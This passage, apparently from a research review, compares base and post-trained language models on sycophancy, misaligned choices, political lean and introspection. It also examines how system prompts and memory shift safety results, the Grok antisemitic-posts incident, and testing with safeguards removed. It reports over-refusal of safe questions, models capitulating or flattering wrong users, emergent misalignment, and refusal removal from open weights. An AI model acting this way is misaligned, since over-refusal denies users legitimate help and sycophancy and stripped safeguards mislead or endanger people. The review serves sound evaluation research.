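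This seems to contradict Yao and colleagues, whose base models changed their answers more often than tuned ones when the prompt contained a claim. But the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Most of Gupta and colleagues' cues are not suggestions from a user. They also report the number of switched answers, and include only questions the model got right without the cue, so a base model that struggles with the test format has fewer answers that can count as switched.

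The largest study of this kind casts doubt on whether capitulation comes from post-training at all. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models on short moral stories. In one, the narrator bakes peanut cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's initial verdict, so every checkpoint started from the same answer. They then compared how often the verdict changed after the user disagreed and after a neutral remark.

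In most model lines, capitulation was present before post-training. It typically changed by 0.11 on a probability scale between the base and release versions, increasing in some lines and decreasing in others. For the base version of OLMo 3 7B, an opposing opinion raised the probability of a changed verdict by 0.54. One possible reason these results conflict with those of Yao and colleagues is that their models were challenged on their own answers, while these models were challenged on verdicts someone else had written. Nobody has yet tested this by running both designs on the same checkpoints.

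Even where averages match, the questions behind them may not. Huang and Cai asked how well an earlier checkpoint predicts which stories a released model will give way on. They began with a prediction based on how the earlier checkpoint behaved without pressure, and then added its behaviour under pressure:

improvement = 1 − (error with pressure data / error without pressure data)

A value of 0 means the pressure data did not help, and 1 means they removed all the remaining error. For six released models, reactions to an opposing opinion gave at most 0.15 when taken from the base model and 0.85 to 0.98 when taken from the checkpoint after preference training. Two assistants from the same base can therefore have different weaknesses. Hermes 3 and Meta's chat model both started from the Llama 3.1 8B base, but on the peanut story, the user's disagreement raised the probability of a changed verdict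 from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes 3 and only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's model.

The exceptions were five OLMo 3 models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, with no supervised fine-tuning. For these, the base model gave values between 0.33 and 0.94. How much we can learn from a base model about the models built on it seems to depend on the training in between.

### A pretraining difference that survives post-training

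To find out what would have happened with different pretraining, researchers have to pretrain several models and then treat them identically, because comparing a base model with its tuned version cannot show this. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did so in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion weights, changing only the text about AI systems. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

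The test had 4,174 questions. Each described a situation, such as designing one's own successor, and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered scenarios from only one part of the test, so the other part shows whether the effect spread to new situations.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, scenarios in the documents | Misaligned choices, new scenarios |
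|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Those results are from the four base models, which then all went through the same post-training on about 2 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. With a system prompt that asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model with ordinary pretraining then chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the scenarios in the documents, and the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI did so 9% of the time. The gap between them shrank from 36 points to 25. Post-training accounts for only part of the ordinary model's drop from 45% to 34%, because the system prompt also lowered the rate.

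Post-training did not always help. The model with the best base score became slightly worse in several settings, and in one comparison it chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time. Tice and colleagues suspect a mismatch in subject matter, because the safety examples in post-training dealt mostly with toxic content and dangerous requests, while the test covered deception and power-seeking.

Post-training also changed the ranking of the models. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI was the worst of the four base models, but after post-training it did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to remove. A developer who discarded the worst base model would have lost a better starting point for post-training than the model trained on ordinary text.

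The experiment is good evidence that pretraining can still affect how a model answers these questions after tuning. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect, since Tice and colleagues could afford only one pretraining run of each kind. Their post-training was also lighter than a commercial developer's, with no reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and more post-training might erase the effect.

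*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) suggests how traces of pretraining might last into a chat model. A persona vector is a direction in a network's internal activity that researchers can add to make the output more sycophantic or malicious, for example. In OLMo 3, such directions formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and directions from early checkpoints still changed the behaviour of the finished chat model. This shows that some internal structure persists through later training, although that training can still change how the model uses it.

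### Resemblance to human behaviour

Psychologists and social scientists sometimes use language models in place of human participants, usually chat models because these are easy to prompt. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested whether chat models are a good choice for this purpose. Their dataset, Psych-201, holds transcripts of behavioural experiments with 208,021 people and about 26 million responses. They recorded the probability that a model gave to each response. A model that resembles people more gives higher probabilities to their choices, including their mistakes.

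Base models did better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step, and 0.07 for models trained to process images. These effects are small, but they were consistent across three model families and persisted when the researchers changed the prompt format. Post-trained models tend to give more predictable answers than people do, which could have lowered their scores. But this can't be the full explanation, because their single most likely answer also matched the human choice less often than the base models' did.

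The gap in human-likeness between base and instruction-tuned models has grown over time. For Qwen models, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models became more human-like over the same period, so a check on an old pair of models would understate today's difference. The cause is probably the usual aims of post-training rather than further training itself. Centaur, which researchers fine-tuned on data from human experiments, resembled people more than its base model did, even on tasks that were new to it.

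### Political leanings

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models and five base models. The chat models scored left of centre on most of the tests, while the base models scored close to the centre, which could mean that post-training introduces the lean.

Rozado did not draw that conclusion, because the base models often failed to answer. On average, 42% of their replies were invalid, compared with 11% for chat models. In a sample Rozado checked by hand, the automatic coding matched the human coding for only 56% of base-model replies, compared with 93% of chat-model replies. The base models' scores were also nearly the same as those produced by picking answers at random, and these tests give a middle score to both random answers and moderate views.

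A little arithmetic shows how random answers hide a real lean. Suppose a score runs from −1 (always against a policy) to 1 (always for it), and a share q of the answers is random. If the remaining answers have an average score s, the test will show:

observed score = (1 − q) × s

If a base model has an underlying lean of s = 0.5 but gives random answers a fraction q = 0.6 of the time, and those answers average to zero, its observed score is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A tuned model with the same lean and no random answers would score 0.5, and a researcher could easily mistake the difference for an effect of post-training.

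Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, reduced this problem by collecting far more answers. They put 239 policy statements to OLMo 3 at each stage of training, with 2,160 answers per statement across different wordings, instructions and repeated runs. The base model and all the later checkpoints leaned the same way on the eight policy issues, differing only in strength. On two of the eight, the base model's lean was too weak to distinguish from zero. Ceron and colleagues attribute the weaker signal to the base model's trouble following instructions.

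They also classified samples of the training text. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, and the model's positions correlated with those in its training text at 0.91 or above from the base model onwards. So OLMo 3's lean probably began in pretraining, and Rozado's neutral base models may have had a lean that the tests could not detect. The evidence covers only one family with checkpoints from every stage, and a correlation across eight issues cannot prove that the text caused the positions.

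### Reports about internal states

In some tests, a tuned model succeeds where its base model shows no sign of the ability. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's models can notice a change in their own internal activity. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a word such as "dust", then added it to the network while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a thought before mentioning the word and then named the word correctly. The score was the success rate minus the rate of false alarms in trials without an injection.

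The Anthropic production models that Lindsey tested gave no false alarms in 100 trials, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.1, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings. The base models gave many false alarms, and none scored above zero. Lindsey concludes that post-training is key to bringing out the ability.

The result leaves open whether post-training creates the ability or only makes it visible. A base model may report an injected thought only because the text is likely to continue that way, and such false alarms could hide any real detection. Results for Anthropic's helpful-only variants, which share a base model with the production versions, support the idea that post-training affects how visible the ability is. Some older production models tended not to take part in the exercise, and several of their helpful-only variants did better, though other helpful-only variants gave many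 false alarms. Two chat models from one base can therefore differ on this test, so a score for "Claude Opus 4" reflects its post-training as much as its pretraining.

### When a base model cannot take the test

The political and introspection tests were written for assistants, so a base model's low score may mean either that it lacks the tendency being tested or that it cannot produce an answer in the expected form. Researchers have several ways to separate these explanations, each with a drawback.

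Yao and colleagues read the probabilities of the letters A to D at the point where the answer should begin, instead of waiting for a written reply. They also ran base models in the chat format and tuned models in the plain format, and found that the format neither created nor removed the main effects. Some tests still had problems. Mistral's base model wrote no letter on up to a tenth of the questions in some datasets. The base version of OLMo 2 stopped answering with letters after the user objected, so they left it out of the capitulation results.

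Huang and Cai screened each checkpoint with questions that had known answers and marked the checkpoints that failed. This screening helps researchers avoid mistaking noise for a finding. However, the base models that pass are the ones that already behave most like assistants, so a comparison limited to them may understate the effect of post-training.

Tice and colleagues instead taught their base models the test format by adding a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions near the end of pretraining. This makes the base scores easier to interpret, but they come from base models that had practiced answering such questions.

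Binz and colleagues largely avoid the problem because their method needs only the probability that the model assigns to a recorded human response. Tests of refusals or deception usually have no such responses to score.

### What developers now call a base model

The comparison also assumes that "base" means the same thing for every model. It once meant a model trained on a large sample of the internet and on no data made for training assistants. Many developers now end pretraining with a stage called mid-training, in which the model still learns to predict text, but the text is higher quality and can include questions with answers, worked solutions and instructions. They still release the resulting model as a "base" model.

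Huang and Cai's results for OLMo 3 7B show that the choice of base checkpoint can change a study's conclusion. When mid-training introduced text with instructions, the effect of an opposing opinion on the model's verdict rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps. A researcher who used the checkpoint from before mid-training as the base would therefore conclude that later training more than doubled capitulation, while one who used the released base model would conclude that post-training changed it little. The rise depends on the format, since it appears when plain labels mark the speakers, and early checkpoints fail the comprehension screen in the chat format.

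Qwen2.5-7B may be another case. It was the only model in Gupta and colleagues' study whose base version followed misleading cues more often than its tuned version (about 5,580 times versus 3,680). Qwen's developers had used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining text and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues mention this as a possible cause, but they could not test it in their experiment.

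Instruction-like text does not always have this effect. Apertus 8B, an open model from Switzerland, had some in its pretraining mix, but its capitulation stayed low until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. In K2-Horizon, another open model, capitulation was present at the earliest checkpoint that Huang and Cai could measure. The models differ in the amount, kind and timing of such text, so the comparison cannot show which of these matters.

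Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, isolated the effect of timing. They made six copies of a partly trained OLMo 2 model with one billion weights and ended each copy's pretraining with a different set of 500 million tokens, about 1% of the amount already used to train the model. One copy was trained on ordinary web text, for example, and another on harmful requests with unsafe drafts and criticism of those drafts. All six then received the same supervised fine-tuning and scored within about a point of each other on refusals, general ability and following instructions.

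The two copies diverged at the next stage, when both received the same preference training on data that was not about safety. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy with web text and by 24.0 in the copy with safety text. The safety text protected refusals only if it came last. A developer who tested the two copies after fine-tuning would have judged them interchangeable, so Lu and colleagues recommend that developers report what a model trained on last.

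The effect almost disappeared when the same 500 million tokens came after about 4 trillion others and so made up a far smaller share of the total. A short final stage may therefore matter little in a large model. But mid-training is often not short. In OLMo 3, it takes about 10% of the computation for pretraining.

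## How much do system prompts and memory change results when the weights stay the same?

System prompts and memory change only the text that the weights receive, but they can move a safety result by tens of percentage points. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of a set of harmless questions outright with its default system prompt and 14% without it. With a memory profile, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sided with users who were in the wrong 45 percentage points more often. Some other models barely changed in similar tests, so the size of the effect also depends on the weights.

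### How earlier text changes the answer

As *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) sets out, a model's reply is a series of draws from its next-token probabilities. Let s be the text before the user's message (the system prompt and any memories), u the message itself, and y1, y2 and so on the tokens of the reply. The probability of a whole reply is:

p(reply | s, u) = p(y1 | s, u) × p(y2 | s, u, y1) × …

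Since s appears in every factor, changing it can change the probability of every possible reply. The first few tokens matter most, because all the later ones depend on them. A reply that opens with "I can't help with that" rarely goes on to give instructions.

A system prompt can change the refusal rate more for some requests than for others, even if it changes the odds of refusal by the same factor for all of them. Suppose a cautious system prompt multiplies those odds by four. If the model used to refuse a request half the time, it now refuses it 80% of the time, but if it used to refuse 98% of the time, the rate only rises to 99.5%. A test made up of blatantly harmful requests could therefore miss an effect that is large on borderline ones.

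Researchers often leave the system prompt empty, which is easy to reproduce and adds none of their own wording. But an empty prompt is only one possible value of s, and few users encounter it, because most products add instructions and many add memories.

A provider may add text to a system prompt that researchers leave blank. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with a blank system prompt, but the provider's servers still inserted the current date. Over one week, the model's accuracy on a difficult science exam varied by up to 4%. Two runs on the same day always gave identical scores, so the date is the likely cause. For a small Llama model, exam accuracy varied about as much across six wordings of the system prompt as across a year of dates, with a standard deviation of 0.78% of the average score. This effect is small, but refusal rates can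 change much more.

### Refusals with and without a default prompt

For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?", and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. They tested the 70-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 with and without the system prompt that Meta originally recommended, and a small Mistral model with and without a "guardrail" prompt. They set the temperature to zero, and people labelled every answer.

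In both models, the safety prompt increased refusals of safe and unsafe questions alike. This could mean that the model got better at telling them apart, or just that it became readier to refuse anything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two with a method from the psychology of perception. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe ones. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

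d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

A higher d′ means that refusals separate unsafe from safe requests better. A lower c means that the model refuses more readily. Applying these formulas to the full refusals in XSTest gives:

| Model and system prompt | Safe questions refused | Unsafe questions refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, no prompt | 14% | 97.5% | 3.0 | −0.4 |
| Llama 2, original default prompt | 38% | 99.5% | 2.9 | −1.1 |
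| Mistral 7B, no prompt | 0.8% | 23.5% | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Mistral 7B, guardrail prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% | 2.5 | 0.1 |

Llama 2's default system prompt made the model more likely to refuse, but no better at telling safe questions from unsafe ones. Mistral's guardrail prompt made its model both more likely to refuse and better at telling the two apart, though the estimate is rough because, without the prompt, the model fully refused only two safe questions. With the guardrail prompt, Mistral's model declined to justify discrimination against Romani or non-binary people but still justified it against disabled or trans people.

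Llama 2's developers dropped the default system prompt after Röttger and colleagues circulated early results and others complained. Researchers who used the recommended settings before that change would have reported very different refusal rates from those who used them afterward, even with the same weights.

Two models and two prompts are too few to show which pattern is typical. Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts, covering eight priorities (such as answering directly, refusing or asking for clarification) at three levels of detail, with three wordings of each combination. They tested 13 models, giving each model the same requests under every prompt. All 13 refused more readily under the "refuse" prompts than under the "answer" prompts, and the average c fell from 0.55 to 0.30. The average d′ varied less, from 2.25 to 2.46 across the eight priorities. More detailed instructions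 also made models readier to refuse but didn't reliably make them better at telling which requests to refuse.

How well models separated harmful from harmless requests, measured by d′, varied much more between models than between prompts. A test under one prompt may therefore give a fair idea of this ability but a poor idea of how often a product built on the model will refuse. The three commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered only 28 to 30 of the requests, so the evidence for them is thinner. A small Llama model sorted the answers into categories, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on 69% of a sample.

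### The same fact in two places

In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models respond differently when a fact about the user appears in the system prompt rather than in the user's own message. They told six commercial models that the user belonged to one of 50 demographic groups, such as socialists or Christians, and asked for a 200-word description of each group. A classifier scored how negative each description was. For each group described, the researchers took the gap between the most and least negative scores across user groups, then averaged these gaps.

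In five of the six models, the average gap was larger when the system prompt named the audience than when the user's message did. The difference was 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.127 for GPT-4o, but −0.003 for GPT-4o mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who help keep workers exploited when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but as people who draw ideas from both left and right when the user's message did so.

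The models also ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as allocating an organ for transplant. Neumann and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's τ. When there are no ties, τ is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. In one transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, C, B, D when the system prompt identified the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user's message did. Five of the six pairs are in the same order, so τ = (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. For five of the six models, rankings differed more from those made without any identity when the identity was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

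Position may not explain all of this, because the wording differed too. The user's message said only "I am" followed by the identity. The system prompt named the identity and then told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". That extra instruction could itself produce partisan descriptions. The experiment shows that the model behaves differently in these two configurations, but it would need to use the same sentence in both places to separate the effect of position from that of wording.

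### Memory and long conversations

Products with memory automatically supply such facts from short notes they extract from past conversations, as *Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes. So when two users type the same question, the weights may process quite different texts.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used a chatbot for their ordinary queries, averaging about 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's full conversation history, and with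 a short memory profile generated from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

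Without context, Gemini 2.5 Pro looks like the least sycophantic of the five, but its sycophancy rate rises to roughly 75% with a memory profile, well above GPT-5.1's. Someone who relied on the first column to choose a model for an assistant with memory could pick the wrong one.

The profile had a much larger effect than the full history in three of the models, even though both came from the same conversations. This may be because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. They had to build their own memory system because companies do not offer their products' memory features through the API.

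Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, provide some evidence that what a prompt says about the user also matters. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users, each containing a claim that called for correction or caution, and measured how often 14 models agreed with the claim instead. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the matching user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. Another user's profile made little difference, so the increase depended on the profile matching the user.

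The profile's effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. It shrank when other text separated the profile from the question. The profile added 3.9 points after about 32,000 tokens of unrelated science and mathematics, and 1.8 points after a conversation with the same invented user. A test that puts the profile right next to the question may therefore overstate the profile's effect late in a long chat.

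Long text with no information about the user had different effects in the two studies. It lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points in the Meta study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, but Jain and colleagues found increases of 5 to 15 points in three of their models. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro was in both studies, and its rate rose by 9 points in Jain's. The studies also used different filler text and definitions of sycophancy, so it is unclear why their results differ. Neither study estimates how often real products flatter their users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used invented people and messages designed to invite agreement, and Jain's group used ten scenarios in which the user was always at fault.

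### Grok on X in July 2025

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and users of the social network X can call on it by typing "@grok" in a post. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted a series of antisemitic comments, which xAI began removing (Bloomberg Government, *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts*, 2025).

xAI later blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which it described as independent of the underlying language model. For about 16 hours, the update had added a set of outdated instructions to the bot's prompt. The company said it had run experiments to find the lines responsible, which Willison (2025) quotes. One told the bot not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The other two told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply "just like a human". According to xAI, these lines led the bot to reinforce hateful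 views already present in a thread. It deleted the instructions and said that no other service using its models had been affected.

xAI also said that its usual procedure was to test a new language model alone, and then to test the complete bot with its system prompt and tools. Even if both tests had gone perfectly, they would have described a bot without the added lines. A test of the weights under ordinary prompts could not have revealed that a later update would add them.

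To test how the weights respond to instructions of this kind, testers could have given the model hateful threads with an instruction to match their tone, and counted how often it wrote hateful replies. Running the same test on other companies' models would show whether Grok did this unusually often. xAI's statement gives no results from its experiments and no comparison with other models. Its account is good evidence that a change in the prompt triggered the posts, but it doesn't show that other weights would have produced them too.

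Others doubted that the added lines were the whole explanation. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) points out that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Czopek thinks Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed too.

Newsday reported that, after an earlier incident, xAI had promised to publish Grok's system prompts. But a published prompt may not include lines that other code adds later, so researchers who copy it into API calls may be testing a different configuration from the deployed one.

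### Should a good model behave well under any prompt?

Some would say the prompt doesn't excuse a model that joins in with hate speech, because a well-trained model would refuse regardless of its instructions. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) defends a similar ideal, that safety behaviour should stay stable across wordings and formats when the underlying intent is the same.

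As a standard for training, this is reasonable for the most serious harms. As a description of an existing model, it is a claim about every prompt in some range:

failure rate under s ≤ limit, for every s in the range

One bad prompt is enough to refute this claim, but one good result does little to support it. Suppose testers draw n system prompts at random from those in use, and the model behaves well under all of them. The largest share q of bad prompts that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies:

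(1 − q)^n = 0.05

q is 95% with one prompt, 26% with ten and about 5% with 60. As with products that share weights, three rewordings of one instruction provide less evidence than three unrelated prompts. Even a large random sample will probably miss a rare accident like Grok's. Testers are more likely to find one by searching for prompts that cause trouble.

Small samples of prompts can still be informative. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of the harm that stored memories can do, first used a system prompt based on ChatGPT's, then repeated 50 of the test items with prompts modelled on those of Claude and Gemini. Neither alternative consistently reduced the failures, so one company's wording probably didn't cause them. However, we can't infer much from three general-purpose assistant prompts about a companion app or a bot with instructions like Grok's.

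The claim also needs a list of behaviours that should stay fixed. A homework app for children should refuse more than a tool for security researchers, so a difference in refusal rates may be what the developers intended. But neither product should agree with a false medical claim because a stored profile suggests that the user believes it.

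## Should a model be tested with its safeguards on or off?

A homework app and a tool for security researchers can run on the same weights with different refusal rates. Testers can also remove the refusals altogether. They test with the safeguards on to estimate what an ordinary user can get from a system, and with them off to estimate what someone who got past them could get from the weights.

A model can score very differently with its safeguards on and off. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that it scored 0 on a set of open-ended questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After they removed the refusals and trained it further in biology, it scored above the human experts' baseline.

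### What each version measures

Let c be the share of dangerous requests on which a model gives useful help if it answers, and r the share that it refuses or a filter blocks. If the refused requests are about as hard for the model as the others, then:

score with safeguards = (1 − r) × c

Suppose model A can help with 80% of dangerous requests but refuses 95% of them, while model B refuses none but can help with only 4%. Both score 4% with their safeguards on. If the safeguards fail, A's score rises to 80% and B's stays at 4%. A test with safeguards off distinguishes A from B, but it doesn't show that A's ordinary users rarely get help with dangerous requests.

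"Safeguards off" can also mean several things, because testers can do without the refusal training, the filters or both.

| Version tested | Refusal training | Filters | What the test estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded system | Present | On | What an ordinary user can obtain |
| Released model without its filters | Present | Off | What the model attempts when nothing blocks it |
| Helpful-only model | Left out or undone | Usually off | What the weights can do |
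| Altered open weights | Undone, often with extra training in a dangerous subject | None, unless the new owner adds them | What a skilled person could make from the download |

### How developers make helpful-only models

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) calls the version without safeguards the "pre-mitigation" model and defines it as one that refuses nothing. Despite the name, this version may not exist as an earlier stage of training. Developers often train a model to be useful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, so they have to make a helpful-only version separately.

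*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made a version of GPT-4o without refusal training. OpenAI left safety-related questions and refusals out of the post-training data, then rewarded the model for answering every query. A developer can also start from a finished model and train the refusals away, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

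A helpful-only model may differ from the released model in more than its refusals. Wang and colleagues gave the helpful-only GPT-4o 44 questions that might draw out malicious or unethical answers, and it scored 7% for misalignment before they had trained it on anything harmful. The bad answers came from a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Safety training had apparently also taught the released model how to treat people in distress. In Lindsey's introspection tests, several helpful-only variants also behaved differently from the production models.

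Attempts to remove refusals can also leave some behind. The helpful-only version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini still refused in some areas, and Bowen and colleagues found refusals in Meta's cybersecurity tests of models "without guardrails". Leftover refusals make a model look less capable than it is. If a helpful-only model can help with 80% of requests but refuses a fifth of those, it scores 64%.

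For some research questions, the choice between the two versions hardly matters. Wang and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow fine-tuning, by training both the ordinary and the helpful-only GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, with three seeds for each dataset. Both versions became highly misaligned, to a similar degree.

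This did not hold for reinforcement learning. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for inaccurate answers, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. They suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning. Each version learns from its own answers, whereas in supervised fine-tuning both learn from the same supplied answers. If a model already writes harmful answers more often, there are more of them for the reward to reinforce. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the supervised and reinforcement learning experiments also used different models.

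### The case for publishing both results

Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should report results both with and without safeguards. The result without safeguards shows how much harm could follow if someone stole the weights or found a way around the refusals. The result with safeguards shows whether they work against the attacks that testers have tried. It sets only a lower bound on the harm, since people keep finding new attacks. Together, the two results give four combinations:

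| | Usually refuses dangerous requests | Often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found** | Probably safe as a hosted service or a download | May be safe now, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model |
| **Dangerous capability found** | May be safe as a restricted service, but not as a download | Unsafe to release in any form until the safeguards improve |

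One objection to running both tests is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, either that the weights can't do anything dangerous or that the safeguards hold. Bowen and colleagues reply that testing with safeguards on also helps with planning, because refusal rates on a harmless model indicate whether the same methods might restrain a dangerous one. This is a good reason to run both tests, though one may still be enough for today's release decision.

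A helpful-only model is also a security risk because it is worth stealing. Bowen and colleagues think strict access controls can manage this risk. They acknowledge that their proposal mainly addresses people who misuse models, with little on models that do harmful things nobody asked for.

Their early 2025 review of company reports found that few gave results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did for o1. Anthropic reported dangerous capabilities for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without defining the term, and gave no results with safeguards. Google tested only the safeguarded version of Gemini 1.5, and said that refusals had become more frequent but gave no rate. Meta's public statement on whether Llama 3.1 could help with chemical or biological weapons was one sentence that didn't identify the version tested. Alibaba published a brief test of a safeguarded Qwen model,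 and DeepSeek's report on V3 included no safety tests. Outside evaluators mostly tested safeguarded models through APIs, possibly because they couldn't get access to anything else.

Bowen and colleagues had the same problem in their own case studies of four commercial models. They estimated capability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which test knowledge relevant to weapons but are mild enough that the models almost never refuse to answer them. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier marked as unsafe.

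| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 have similar scores in the first column and very different scores in the second. If 60% accuracy counts as dangerous, GPT-4o falls in the worst of the four combinations, while o1 might be safe as a restricted service. If the limit is 80%, none of the four models has a dangerous capability, and GPT-4o's compliance is a warning about later models. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a shorter version of the paper, Bowen and colleagues call their limits of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance arbitrary.

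The compliance figures are also imprecise. For example, five compliant answers out of 39 would be 13%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 27%. The data show that GPT-4o complied more often than the others, but they can't establish that the other three are below the 20% limit. The capability test is only a proxy, since a model that can answer a multiple-choice question can't necessarily guide someone through a dangerous procedure. However, in a check on Llama 3 models, versions fine-tuned to be helpful-only refused much less but were no more accurate on the chemistry questions, which suggests that refusals had not been hiding extra knowledge on this test.

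A low rate of compliance with harmful requests in an API test may come from the model's weights or from a separate filter. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, because the filter would stay on the company's servers, while the effects of refusal training would remain in the weights until someone trained them away.

### When anyone can change the weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough skill and computing power can fine-tune them. Earlier developers had often judged the risk of an open release by testing how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues see a key flaw in this test, because it covers only the version the developer released. In *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI likewise accepts that tests of an open release should cover the changes a malicious group could feasibly make.

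The relevant population is therefore larger than S(m), the set of systems that people could build on the weights m. Let A(m) be the set of altered weights that someone could make from m with a given level of skill and money, including m itself. The worst case is then:

worst case(m) = max over m′ in A(m) of [max over s in S(m′) of score(s)]

If a company keeps its weights secret and offers no fine-tuning, outsiders can use only the deployed model unless they steal the weights. A fine-tuning service lets customers create other versions by altering weights they never download. Bowen and colleagues therefore criticise Google for letting customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 on unrestricted data while publishing no results for the model without safeguards.

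Before releasing gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tried to estimate the worst case by playing the role of an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They made one version without refusals and others with further training in biology or cybersecurity.

Altering the model changed the results much more in biology than in cybersecurity. On the open-ended biology questions, it raised the model's score from 0% to above the human experts' score of about 20%. The altered model still did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and on simulated networks every version scored 0% unless it received hints.

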